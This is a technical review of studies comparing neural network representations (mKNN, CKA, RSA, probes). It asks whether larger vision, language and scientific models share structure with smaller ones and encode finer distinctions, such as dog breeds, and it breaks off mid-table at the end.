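### Why more inputs make a fixed k a finer test

Suppose a collection of 1,000 pictures includes 11 of dogs. In any network that groups the dogs together, the ten nearest neighbours of each dog are the other ten dogs. At k = 10, each dog therefore has the same neighbours in any two such networks, even if only one of them separates breeds.

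A million pictures in the same proportions include 11,000 dogs. If 110 of them are border collies, a network that separates breeds can fill each collie's list of 10 nearest neighbours with other collies. The score now depends on which collies are closest, and one network might place those in the same pose closest together while another does so for those with the same colouring. k is still 10, but the neighbourhood has shrunk from 1 per cent of the collection to 0.001 per cent.

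The ratio k/n, the number of neighbours divided by the number of inputs, therefore sets the level of detail. Shi and colleagues checked this on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. At the same ratio, typical scores for k = 100 were within 4 per cent of those for k = 10, although scores for k = 1 differed by up to 19 per cent. A finer test does not always give a lower score, since two identical representations score 1 at any density. But "local" agreement, meaning shared neighbours, is not necessarily agreement on fine structure, because ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs can still be a coarse neighbourhood.

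Similarity scores also depend on the mix of inputs. When Koepke and colleagues used one picture from each ImageNet class, pairs of vision models had mKNN scores between 0.48 and 0.68. With twenty pictures per class, the scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.82, because the nearest neighbours were now mostly pictures of the same class. Two models that recognised the class but chose ten of its 19 other pictures at random would share, on average, 10/19, or 53 per cent, of their neighbours.

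Koepke and colleagues also use a version of mKNN that fixes the radius around each input instead of the number of neighbours. They set the radius on a small reference collection and keep it as the collection grows. The neighbourhoods gain members but cover the same range of distances, so the level of detail stays roughly constant.

### Measuring the levels separately

Within-category RSA removes coarse structure by correlating only the distances between members of the same category, then averaging the correlations over categories. In the example, this lowers the score for B and C from 0.90 to −0.5. The opposite method removes the structure within categories by replacing each category with the average of its members and comparing only those averages.

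What counts as fine structure depends on the labels. Koepke and colleagues use ImageNet's classes, which for dogs are breeds. Their within-class scores therefore compare photographs of one breed, while differences between breeds fall under their between-class scores. A test of detail within the concept "dog" would have to pool all the breeds into one category. It would also need enough pictures, since four pictures give only six pairwise distances, while 50 give 1,225.

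Truncation to the top modes needs no labels. It rebuilds both representations from their j strongest modes, computes RSA, and repeats this for larger j. With one mode each, models B and C are identical to model A, and their RSA is 1. With all their modes, RSA falls to 0.90, so the disagreement must come from the weaker modes. CKA falls only from 1 to 0.96 because it gives those modes little weight.

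Such a fall could also occur if the weak modes contained only noise. Koepke and colleagues check for this by comparing each truncated representation with the same model's full one, and find that the match improves as they add modes. This is a weak test, because the match must reach 1 once all the modes are included, even if some are noise. Comparing two models trained on the same kind of data is more informative, since independent noise would lower their agreement too. Truncation also sorts modes by strength, so it separates coarse structure from fine only if the stronger modes carry the broad distinctions.

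### Whether the model uses a distinction

All these scores depend only on the representations, so they don't measure how the rest of the network uses those representations. If the next layer of model B gave zero weight to dog size, every score would stay the same.

A score can also change when the output does not, because networks that compute the same function can have different kernels. If we triple model B's size coordinates and divide the next layer's weights on them by three, the size modes become nine times as strong, from 0.2 to 1.8, and the CKA with model A falls from 0.98 to 0.48.

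Xiong and colleagues cite a proof that their distance between kernels equals the average difference, over randomly chosen tasks, between the signals that linear readouts would extract from the two representations. The distance therefore reflects information that a readout could extract, which the network itself may not use.

Ding and colleagues propose testing whether networks that a score rates as more different also differ more in performance. In some of their tests on unfamiliar data, none of the scores they examined predicted differences in performance better than chance. To find out whether a network uses the distinction between a collie and a bulldog, researchers have to change the part of its representation that encodes the distinction and see whether the output changes.

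## Comparisons of trained models: what they share, and at what level of detail

Since 2024, researchers have argued over how much trained models have in common, with each of the main studies responding to an earlier one. Most of these studies compare language models with vision models. Only a few results come from pairs of models that differ mainly in size, but those are the most relevant to whether small and large networks represent a dog at different levels of detail.

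### Stronger models agree more

Huh and colleagues started with 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and objective. They grouped the models by average performance on a benchmark of varied image tasks, then measured mKNN within each group on photographs of places. The best models had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more.

This pattern doesn't fit the simplest account of how small networks differ from large ones, which is the linear theory. In that theory, two narrow networks trained on the same data keep the same strong modes, so weak models should resemble one another. But the weak models in this comparison differed in training data and objectives, and some had random parameters, so their variety may have little to do with size.

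Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more nearest neighbours it shared with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Agreement was highest for CLIP, a vision model that learns from pictures together with their captions, but fell when CLIP was trained further on the narrower task of classifying ImageNet pictures.

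The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, whereas unrelated models would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or reflects "major differences left to explain". Longer captions raised the scores, so missing information in the captions explains part of the gap.

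These comparisons relate agreement to performance, so they don't isolate model size.

### Local or global agreement

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, correcting each score for chance agreement and for the search over layers. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, so capability accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in CKA instead of 74 per cent. The correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85.

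The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that models converge on local neighbourhoods and not on the whole kernel. A version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs showed no agreement beyond chance, so the models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were.

A second experiment, by Gröger and colleagues, is more informative about size. It compared four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model, with the same families of language models. With the two larger video models, agreement, measured by mKNN, rose with the capability of the language model. The smaller video models limited agreement no matter how large the language model was. Huh and colleagues proposed that each model's capacity caps agreement, which would produce this pattern. The mKNN score doesn't show which part of the structure the small video models lacked.

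Shi and colleagues dispute the finding about CKA because the correction can remove or reverse a trend. They tested four families of language models against 17 vision models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models, where 1 means CKA always rises with size.

| Language models | Parameters | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
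| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layers in advance, the correction no longer reversed the trend in any family. It therefore remains unclear whether whole kernels converge. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA rows are weak evidence, because such a trend could easily arise by chance in a family with only three sizes.

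Pythia is the most useful of the four families for studying size, because its models span a hundredfold range of sizes and were all trained on the same text. Its larger language models agreed more with vision models, even after correction. However, depth and width increased together, so the result can't separate their effects.

### Agreement on links and agreement on distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways, and either difference could explain the contrast that Gröger and colleagues found. mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them.

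To separate them, You et al. needed a global score that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree. Building one means going through all possible links between pairs of items, from shortest to longest, and keeping a link only if it joins two groups that are not yet connected. The resulting tree connects all n items with n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

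All 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size. The overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN across the pairs. You et al. conclude that agreement on which items belong together extends to the global level.

They then required the models to agree on distances as well. Each shared link counted with a weight of

w = exp( −|log d_A − log d_B| / τ )

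where d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. The table shows the effect of making the test stricter. The second column is a calculated example, and the last two give the measured results.

| Tolerance τ | Weight of a link whose two lengths differ by 10% | Local agreement left | Global agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
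| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Local and global agreement fell almost equally, so the requirement to match distances mattered more than whether the comparison was local or global. This fall was expected because a tolerance of 0.01 gives almost no weight to a link whose two lengths differ by more than a few per cent. The trend with model size is more informative, because the advantage of larger models shrank as the test became stricter. Larger models therefore agreed more about which items were linked, but not much more about exact distances.

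Shi and colleagues question whether the tree adds much to nearest neighbours. The tree always includes the link between an item and its nearest neighbour, because the item is still unconnected when the procedure reaches that link. In their measurements, about 88 per cent of the links that two models shared were of this kind. In at least 93 per cent of pairs, the models shared more of the remaining links than chance would explain, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this additional overlap grew with size. The evidence for global convergence is therefore weaker than the correlation of 0.968 suggests.

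They also tested whether vision and language models put the distances between items in the same order but stretch them differently. They first fitted the best straight line from one model's squared distances to the other's, then allowed any increasing curve. The curve explained only a further 0.04 to 0.12 per cent of the difference. So the models rank many pairs of items differently by distance, and rescaling the distances would not make them agree.

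### From a thousand items to fifteen million

An item's ten nearest neighbours among only 1,024 items can be just loosely similar to it, so Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections.

The mKNN score between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million captioned web pictures at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Many of the remaining matches in the large collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. When the researchers set k to 1 per cent of the collection, the score stayed stable.

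Koepke and colleagues use a picture of a car to illustrate how nearest neighbours change as the collection grows. In a small collection, the picture's nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same model of car for the language model, both of which are reasonable matches.

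The original trend, in which stronger language models agreed more with DINOv2, also depended on the level of detail. It was no longer noticeable with a million items and k = 10, but it returned with k = 10,000, which restores the original ratio of k to collection size. Fine agreement still fell when both models were replaced with larger ones (DINOv2-giant and OpenLLaMA-13B), when the best layers were chosen again for each collection, and when the captions were rewritten to about 500 words, although the longer captions raised the scores overall. In smaller tests, the agreement of video and audio models with language models fell in the same way.

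Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to this change of scale. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, so the two studies differ mainly in emphasis. The low scores show that the models differ only in fine distinctions, which doesn't undermine the finding that stronger models are more alike at the coarse level.

Part of the fall may come from the test itself. Many pictures can fit one caption, and the mKNN score is lower when the vision model chooses a different picture that also fits. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of generated pictures per caption from 1 to 12, mKNN at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA hardly changed. The large collections contained no exact duplicate captions, but many of their captions could still describe more than one picture.

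Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in 36 newer language models. It partly continued when they measured performance by predicting text or completing everyday scenarios. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. The line fitted to the 19 original models predicted this agreement less accurately than the newer models' average would have. Models trained only on text prediction levelled off too, so later fine-tuning doesn't explain this. However, the newest models tested date from 2025, and today's best are much stronger.

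### Agreement within and between classes

To separate coarse structure from fine, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of different lengths for labelled ImageNet pictures. They used the agreement between good vision models as a same-modality ceiling. On RSA, two DINOv2 models agreed at about 0.95, and DINOv2 agreed with its successor, DINOv3, at about 0.82. Language models from different families agreed at 0.94 to 0.98, even on how items are arranged within a class.

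The next table gives the agreement between vision and language models as a share of the vision ceiling. For class averages, this share is the vision-language score of 0.79 divided by 0.94, the score of the weakest pair of vision models.

| What the score compares | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| All pictures, CKA | 83–92% |
| All pictures, RSA | 51–58% |
| Class averages, RSA | 84% |
| Pictures within each class, RSA | 77–85% |

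Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but arrange fine structure differently. Their best evidence comes from rebuilding each model's representations from only the strongest modes. Agreement between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), peaked at 0.75 with three modes and fell to 0.55 with all modes included. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models lost almost no agreement as weaker modes were added. Across 12 language models, agreement peaked at three modes in 23 of 24 tests.

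The high agreement within classes doesn't fit well with the conclusion that the models share only coarse structure. If that were true, the score within classes should be the lowest in the table, but it is far above the score for all pictures. Disagreement about distances within classes also can't explain the low overall score, because with 15 pictures from each of 1,000 classes, fewer than one pair in a thousand comes from the same class.

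The models could agree fairly well at each of the two levels and still agree poorly overall if they weight the levels differently. For example, three photographs of border collies and three of bulldogs might show each breed at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a scale from indoors to open country. In both models, the distance between two photographs is the difference in position, plus a fixed amount if the breeds differ. That amount is 0.5 in the vision model and 10 in the language model.

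Within each breed, the two models order the distances identically, so RSA is 1, but over all 15 pairs it is only 0.43. The vision model places a collie and a bulldog in the same room closer together than two collies in different settings, and the language model does the opposite. The models represent the same distinctions but weight them differently, much as they do with the pose and model of the car.

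This account would also explain why agreement rises when Koepke and colleagues average the pictures in each class, since averaging removes most of the variation in setting. If the account is right, multiplying one model's within-class differences by a suitable constant should raise the overall score.

Two details of the method could also contribute to the contrast. The researchers searched for the best layers separately for each kind of score, so the models may agree within classes at one depth and between classes at another. The percentages depend on the ceiling. If vision models agree less with one another within classes, a language model can reach a higher percentage of that ceiling with a lower score.

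The evidence supports the claim that vision and language models organise their representations differently, but it doesn't show that they share only broad categories. Agreement was fairly high when class averages were compared, and because ImageNet's dog classes are breeds, that comparison includes differences between breeds. However, few of the class pairs consist of two breeds.

In their more careful version of the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues predict full convergence only if the inputs carry enough information, which allows for some of this disagreement. Koepke and colleagues reply that lengthening captions beyond 100 to 250 words stopped improving agreement, which was still well below the ceiling. This makes missing information a weaker explanation but doesn't rule it out, since even a very long caption omits much of what a picture shows.

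Phillip Isola, the senior author of the hypothesis paper, has continued to defend the general idea. In January 2026, before Koepke and colleagues released their study, he told Quanta Magazine that vision and language models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". Koepke and colleagues thank Isola in their study for discussing their disagreements openly. Isola (2025) earlier announced work from his laboratory on "eliciting higher alignment", a phrase implying that standard comparisons may understate how much models can agree.

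### Small and large models given the same kind of data

The dog remark concerns two sizes of the same sort of network, so disagreement between a vision model and a language model is little evidence about it. More relevant are the control comparisons by Koepke and colleagues, who gave the same captions to OpenLLaMA models with 3 and 13 billion parameters. At k = 1, mKNN stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the collection grew from 1,024 captions to a million. This means that even with a million candidates, both models chose the same nearest neighbour for about six captions in ten.

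Such agreement would be very unlikely if the smaller model lacked most of the larger one's fine distinctions. For example, suppose the large model distinguished every caption, but the small model merged them into groups of ten. In the small model, the other nine captions in a group would be equally close to any given caption, so a random pick among them would match the large model's closest caption only about 11 per cent of the time.

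The corresponding scores for the base and giant versions of DINOv2, which have roughly 90 million and 1.1 billion parameters, were between 0.35 and 0.45. However, Meta trained the smaller DINOv2 models to imitate the largest one, which probably makes them more alike than independently trained models would be. DINOv2-base and CLIP, which were trained with different recipes, agreed less, but their scores were still much more stable than those between vision and language models. Over the same range of collections, same-modality scores fell by at most half, while the score between vision and language at k = 1 fell to about a fiftieth of its initial value.

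Shi and colleagues estimated how quickly mKNN at k = 10 fell for different types of pair as their collection of captioned photographs grew 64-fold. The last column below follows from the typical rate for each type.

| Models compared | Power of collection size that the score follows | Score left after a 64-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | 2% |
| Vision and language models | −0.57 | 9% |
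| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| Two Pythia models of 410 million parameters | −0.01 | 96% |

The Pythia models differed only in their random seeds, and their agreement hardly changed as the test became finer. This suggests that chance differences in training do not always disrupt the fine structure of language models. Agreement between the OpenLLaMA models was similarly stable, although they differ fourfold in size.

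Neither study shows how much of the disagreement is due to model size. That would require comparing a 3-billion-parameter model with both a 13-billion-parameter model and another 3-billion-parameter model, using the same captions. If both comparisons gave a score of 0.6, the larger model's extra parameters would not have changed the fine structure that the score measures. A higher score for the same-size pair would suggest that size has an effect.

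Near-identical captions may also raise agreement. Koepke and colleagues removed exact duplicates but kept captions that differed by only a word or two. Almost any language model will choose such a near-copy as a caption's nearest neighbour, so part of the score of 0.6 may reflect shared wording rather than a shared understanding of what the captions describe.

Vision models showed more evidence of an effect of size. When Koepke and colleagues used one picture from each ImageNet class, pairs of models from the same family agreed most, while pairs that included small models or came from different families agreed least. Because each class has only one picture, a border collie's ten nearest neighbours all belong to other classes, and for a good model many of them will probably be other dog breeds. The score for dogs therefore largely reflects which breeds a model represents as similar.

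With 20 pictures per class, the scores were higher and closer together. Small vision models seem to group pictures of the same class much as larger ones do, but their similarities between classes seem to match those of larger models less closely. The scores can't show whether a small model fails to separate some breeds or separates them but arranges them differently.

The OpenLLaMA comparison is therefore the best evidence here that models of different sizes can share fine structure, and the vision results show that they don't always. But even the smallest of these models is far larger than the million-parameter network in the remark about dogs.

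### Models of matter, from a million parameters to a billion

Scientific models cover that range. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models that represent molecules, materials or proteins. Those that work from atomic positions have 0.7 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

On materials like those in their training data, models that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to those of UMA Medium. UMA Medium was the best performer and the largest of the models that use atomic positions. The neighbour-based score that Edamadaka and colleagues used gave similar results to a global one. The effective number of dimensions varied little between models. It was about 5 for a set of small molecules and about 10 for a more varied set of materials, so it seemed to depend more on the data than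 on the model.

Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that models of "vastly different capacities" learn very similar representations, but the comparisons they cite within two model families support a narrower claim. Every version of Orb V3 has about 25.5 million parameters, and the EquiformerV2 models range from 31 to 154 million, a factor of five.

MACE-OFF, a family of much smaller models with 0.7 to 4.7 million parameters, is closer to what Huh and colleagues imagined. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was unlike those of the other strong models. Its small size may not explain the difference, because MACE-OFF also learned from different data. Edamadaka and colleagues found that on familiar materials, two models with different designs but the same training data agreed more than two with the same design but different data. The larger Orb V3 models also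 did better than MACE-OFF on a more varied benchmark, so the difference in representation may reflect MACE-OFF's narrower range.

Edamadaka and colleagues also asked whether weak models hold less information than strong ones or different information. They used a score called information imbalance, which measures how well one representation predicts another, separately in each direction. If a weak model were a coarser version of a strong one, the strong model's representation should predict the weak model's better than the weak predicts the strong. On familiar materials, weak models instead held largely unrelated information, and prediction was poor in both directions. This agrees with what Huh and colleagues found for weak vision models.

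Almost all the models performed poorly on large molecules unlike those in their training data, but had very similar representations of them. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute this to all the representations lacking features needed to describe such molecules. By analogy, two networks that had never learned to tell dog breeds apart could represent dogs very similarly because neither represented the breeds.

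## Looking inside models: do larger ones draw more distinctions within a concept?

A similarity score between two models can't show how much detail either one encodes, so researchers also examine models individually, most often with a linear probe.

### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's representations while leaving the network itself unchanged. For each label c, the probe learns a vector of weights w(c) and a constant b(c), and gives an input x the score

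score(c) = ⟨w(c), f(x)⟩ + b(c)

A probe scores each possible label and outputs the one with the highest score. If a probe trained on some pictures of spaniels and terriers also classifies new pictures correctly, the representation separates the two breeds.

A probe can detect distinctions that barely affect a similarity score. In the example of four dogs and four cats, Models A and B had a CKA of 0.98, although only Model B separated large dogs from small ones. A probe could detect this difference in Model B by giving a large weight to the faint direction that encodes it, but no probe could detect it in Model A.

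A probe could score perfectly whether all breeds are equally far apart or similar breeds lie close together, so high accuracy doesn't show how breeds are arranged. Comparisons across sizes also tend to favour large models, because their layers are wider. The smallest DINOv2 model represents a picture with 384 numbers and the largest with 1,536, so a probe on the largest has four times as many weights to adjust for each label.

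### Gains from size on coarse and fine labels

*DINOv2* (2023) tested four sizes of its vision model, from about 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent. The last column is the share of the smallest model's errors that the largest one avoids.

| Test | Small | Base | Large | Giant | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places205, 205 kinds of scene | 62.9 | 66.2 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 12% |
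| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 29% |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 88.1 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 91.6 | 29% |
| iNaturalist 2018, about 8,000 species | 69.0 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 41% |
| iNaturalist 2021, 10,000 species | 74.2 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 45% |

Scores rose most with model size on the two collections with thousands of species. This fits the theories in which extra capacity goes to distinctions that are rarely useful. But most of the gain came before the step from large to giant, which nearly quadrupled the size and added about one point or less on every test. The smaller models learned by imitating the largest, so the gaps might be wider between models trained independently.

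The wider layers don't explain the whole gain. The developers also classified ImageNet pictures by a vote among their nearest neighbours, which needs no learned weights and depends directly on the kernel. Accuracy rose from 79.0 per cent for the small model to 83.5 per cent for both the large and giant models.

None of these tests measures only coarse distinctions, since about one in eight ImageNet classes is a dog breed. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports tests of CLIP with a wider range of labels. The next table compares two of CLIP's image networks, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, which has about three and a half times as many parameters.

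| Test | B/16 | L/14 | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 broad classes | 96.2 | 98.0 | 1.8 | 47% |
| Oxford Pets, 37 breeds of cat and dog | 93.1 | 95.1 | 2.0 | 29% |
| Birdsnap, 500 bird species | 67.8 | 77.0 | 9.2 | 29% |
| FGVC Aircraft, 100 aircraft variants | 59.5 | 69.4 | 9.9 | 24% |

In percentage points, the larger CLIP network gained about five times as much on birds and aircraft as on broad classes, but it cut errors by the largest proportion on the broad classes. Malashin and colleagues' comparison of two ResNets showed the same pattern. But on VOC2007, also a broad test, with 20 everyday categories, the larger CLIP network closed only 4 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. So whether size adds more fine detail than coarse structure depends on the test and on how one measures the gain. The larger CLIP network also divides pictures into smaller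 patches, which may itself help with fine detail.

Even fairly small networks separate breeds well. CLIP's developers also probed EfficientNet, a family of image networks trained on ImageNet. EfficientNet-B1, with about 8 million parameters, reached 93.4 per cent on the 37 breeds. EfficientNet-B7, which has about 66 million parameters and takes larger pictures as input, reached 95.2 per cent. ImageNet's labels name breeds, so these networks were trained to tell breeds apart. EfficientNet-B1 doesn't merge all dogs into one point, though it is still larger than the network in the remark about the dog.

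Dogs may be an unusually easy case. *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?* (2026) reports that a model built on DINOv2 reached about 87 per cent accuracy on Stanford Dogs, a collection of pictures of 120 breeds, and did not improve significantly when the resolution rose from 336 to 448 pixels. The researchers suggest that proportions, coat and build identify a breed without close inspection. They also note that the pictures come from ImageNet, which DINOv2's developers used to guide their selection of training data. A test on dogs could therefore understate how much a larger model helps with subjects that the training data cover less well.

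### The same pictures at several levels

Tests with different labels usually also use different pictures, so if larger models improve more on one test than on another, the pictures may be the reason. Varying only the labels avoids this problem. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) comes close to doing so with three sizes of CLIP. For each WordNet group of ImageNet classes, it averages the vectors of the classes and ranks ImageNet pictures by their similarity to that average. The score is average precision, which is 1 if every picture in the group ranks above all others.

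| Groups | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, near the top of WordNet | 0.160 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Narrow, far down in WordNet | 0.529 | 0.567 | 0.575 |

From small to large, the score rose by 0.034 for broad groups and 0.046 for narrow ones. Going from base to large raised the score only for narrow groups, and by just 0.008. Every group contained at least five classes, so a narrow group could be a family of breeds but not a single breed. Two related models trained with extra information about the objects in each picture scored 0.14 to 0.15 higher than CLIP on broad groups, about four times the gain from size. The researchers caution that those models also differ in other ways.

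None of these studies directly measures detail within one concept while varying only model size. That would require dog pictures labelled at several levels, such as spaniel, cocker spaniel and English cocker spaniel, and networks of several sizes trained on the same data. Researchers could then train one probe per level for each network. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) uses this design on a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both pictures and text. At the finest level of a plant taxonomy, with 4,271 classes, the probe reached 65 per cent. Repeating the test on models of different sizes would show at which level the small ones start to fall behind.

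### How training changes the level of detail

How a network learns can matter more than its size. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports that average accuracy on fine-grained tests rose by 0.6 per cent from the base to the large DINOv2 model, and by 0.3 per cent from large to giant. DINOv2-base scored 9.49 per cent higher on Stanford Dogs than BEiT3-large, a larger network that learned mainly by reconstructing missing parts of its input. DINOv2 and CLIP-like models learn partly by telling pictures apart, which rewards them for representing similar animals differently.

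Training on coarse captions can also remove detail from a representation. Models that answer questions about pictures usually pass the output of a vision network through a small connecting module, trained on captions, before it reaches the language model. In one such model, LLaVA, a probe for dog breeds was 81.2 per cent accurate on the module's input and 78.1 per cent accurate on its output. Retraining the module on captions that named the exact category raised accuracy on its output to 80.7 per cent. The vision network was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the more detailed captions.

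This effect complicates comparisons within the CLIP family, because CLIP trains an image network and a text network together. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) varied the size of each separately. In models trained on 12 million pairs, enlarging the text network improved probes of the image network more than enlarging the image network did, except with the smallest image network. This held for both ImageNet and fine-grained tests. The probes don't use the text network, so an image network can gain detail without getting larger. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reports that probe accuracy rises steadily as CLIP models and their training data grow, but that rise can't be attributed to the image network's size alone.

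In other comparisons, the larger model was also trained differently. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026), replacing one vision network with a larger one trained on different data raised scores by 4.5 points on fine-grained tests and 1.2 points on general ones, provided that the connecting module had been trained first. The 7-billion-parameter model in *DINOv3* (2025) reached 89.8 per cent on iNaturalist 2021, about four points above the largest DINOv2 model, but it also benefited from new data and a new training method.

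### What a model can name

Gains from size are often much larger on tests where the model must name the breed. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on Stanford Dogs rose from 31 per cent with 7 billion parameters to 53 per cent with 32 billion. On aircraft, it rose only from 40 to 43 per cent.

Most of the larger version's extra parameters are in its language model, so the gain may come from knowledge of breed names and better reasoning instead of finer vision. The LLaVA results support this explanation. LLaVA's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about bird species ranged from about 30 to nearly 90 per cent depending on the species, but became consistently high after fine-tuning on an equal number of examples of each. The species were almost absent from its original image training, and the researchers attribute the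 uneven accuracy to what its language model had already learned.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compared language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, attached to vision networks, on everyday categories and dog breeds. The larger models did somewhat better on average, but the difference between coarse and fine recognition remained. Models with stronger instruction training gained less from size.

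### Where language models place "dog"

A language model has a vector, called an unembedding, for each word it can produce. To predict the next word, it computes a vector for the text so far and takes its inner product with every unembedding. The model assigns higher probabilities to words with higher inner products.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) study how these vectors encode that a dog is a kind of mammal. They look for a vector for "animal" that raises the probability of animal words when added to the text's vector. A step from "bird" to "fish" should then change which animal the model predicts but not whether it predicts an animal. They use this kind of requirement to derive that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is perpendicular to the general concept's vector. For example, the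 "animal" vector is perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors (Choe, conference slides, 2025).

An idealised version with five dimensions would look like this:

| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| Animal | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Mammal | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Spaniel | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
| Terrier | (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) |

The vector at each level is the vector from the level above plus a new direction. A model that didn't represent breeds would place spaniels and terriers at the vector for "dog", and the levels above would stay the same. In this geometry, a larger model could add detail without changing the coarse structure it shares with a smaller one.

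Park and colleagues found roughly this pattern for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma, a language model from Google. The 2025 version of the paper adds LLaMA-3, from Meta. The two models differ in design and training data, so the results don't show whether the geometry changes with size.

The pattern may also say little about what the models learned. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", and reports that the same shapes and right angles appear with random, untrained word vectors. Random vectors with 2,048 entries, the number in the Gemma model, are almost perpendicular to one another. Suppose there are ten animal words, four of which are mammals, and all ten vectors have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular. If each concept's vector is the average of its words, then

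⟨animal, mammal⟩ = 4 × (1/10 × 1/4) = 1/10

⟨animal, animal⟩ = 10 × (1/10 × 1/10) = 1/10

The difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors is therefore perpendicular to the "animal" vector, even though the vectors contain no information about meaning. This happens because mammal words are a subset of animal words. Random vectors are closer to perpendicular in more dimensions, so a wider model would pass the test more easily whether or not it had learned more. Comparing models of different sizes would require a random baseline of the same width for each model.

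### A hierarchy from word statistics

A stronger test is to check which words the vectors group together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often. They study word2vec, an older method whose word vectors come from the largest modes of a table close to the pointwise mutual information in Huh and colleagues' argument. They prove that, for a regular tree of concepts, the modes separating broad branches are stronger than those separating the finer branches below them.

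Their example has seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", and these divide into "flower" and "tree", and "bird" and "fish". With the rate of decay that Nava and Wyart fitted to real text, the four strongest modes are:

| Mode | Strength |
|---|---|
| All words on the same side | 3.5 |
| Animals against plants | 2.7 |
| Birds against fish | 1.8 |
| Flowers against trees | 1.8 |

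Narrow word vectors keep only the strongest modes, as in the linear theory of Saxe and colleagues, so two-dimensional vectors would lose the distinction between birds and fish. Here wider vectors capture more detail because of the statistics of text, without any preference for simple solutions.

Nava and Wyart found the same coarse-to-fine order in the word vectors of Gemma 2B, across thousands of small trees sampled from WordNet. The match weakened when they randomly reassigned the vectors to words, so random geometry doesn't explain it. Their model of word statistics also reproduces the right angles that Park and colleagues reported. But they tested only one language model, and the link between width and detail is proved for word2vec, not for transformers.

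### Decoding the parent of a concept

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) examined four language models from two families. They estimated a linear map from a model's vector for a concept, such as "dolphin", to its later vector for the parent, such as "cetacean". Inverting the map gave a direction for every parent. They then checked whether a new concept best matched the direction of its correct parent. To test whether the model used these directions, they subtracted the original parent's direction, added a different parent's, and recorded how often the model came to prefer the replacement parent.

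| Model | Correct parent found, organisms | Successful changes, organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.80 | 0.12 |

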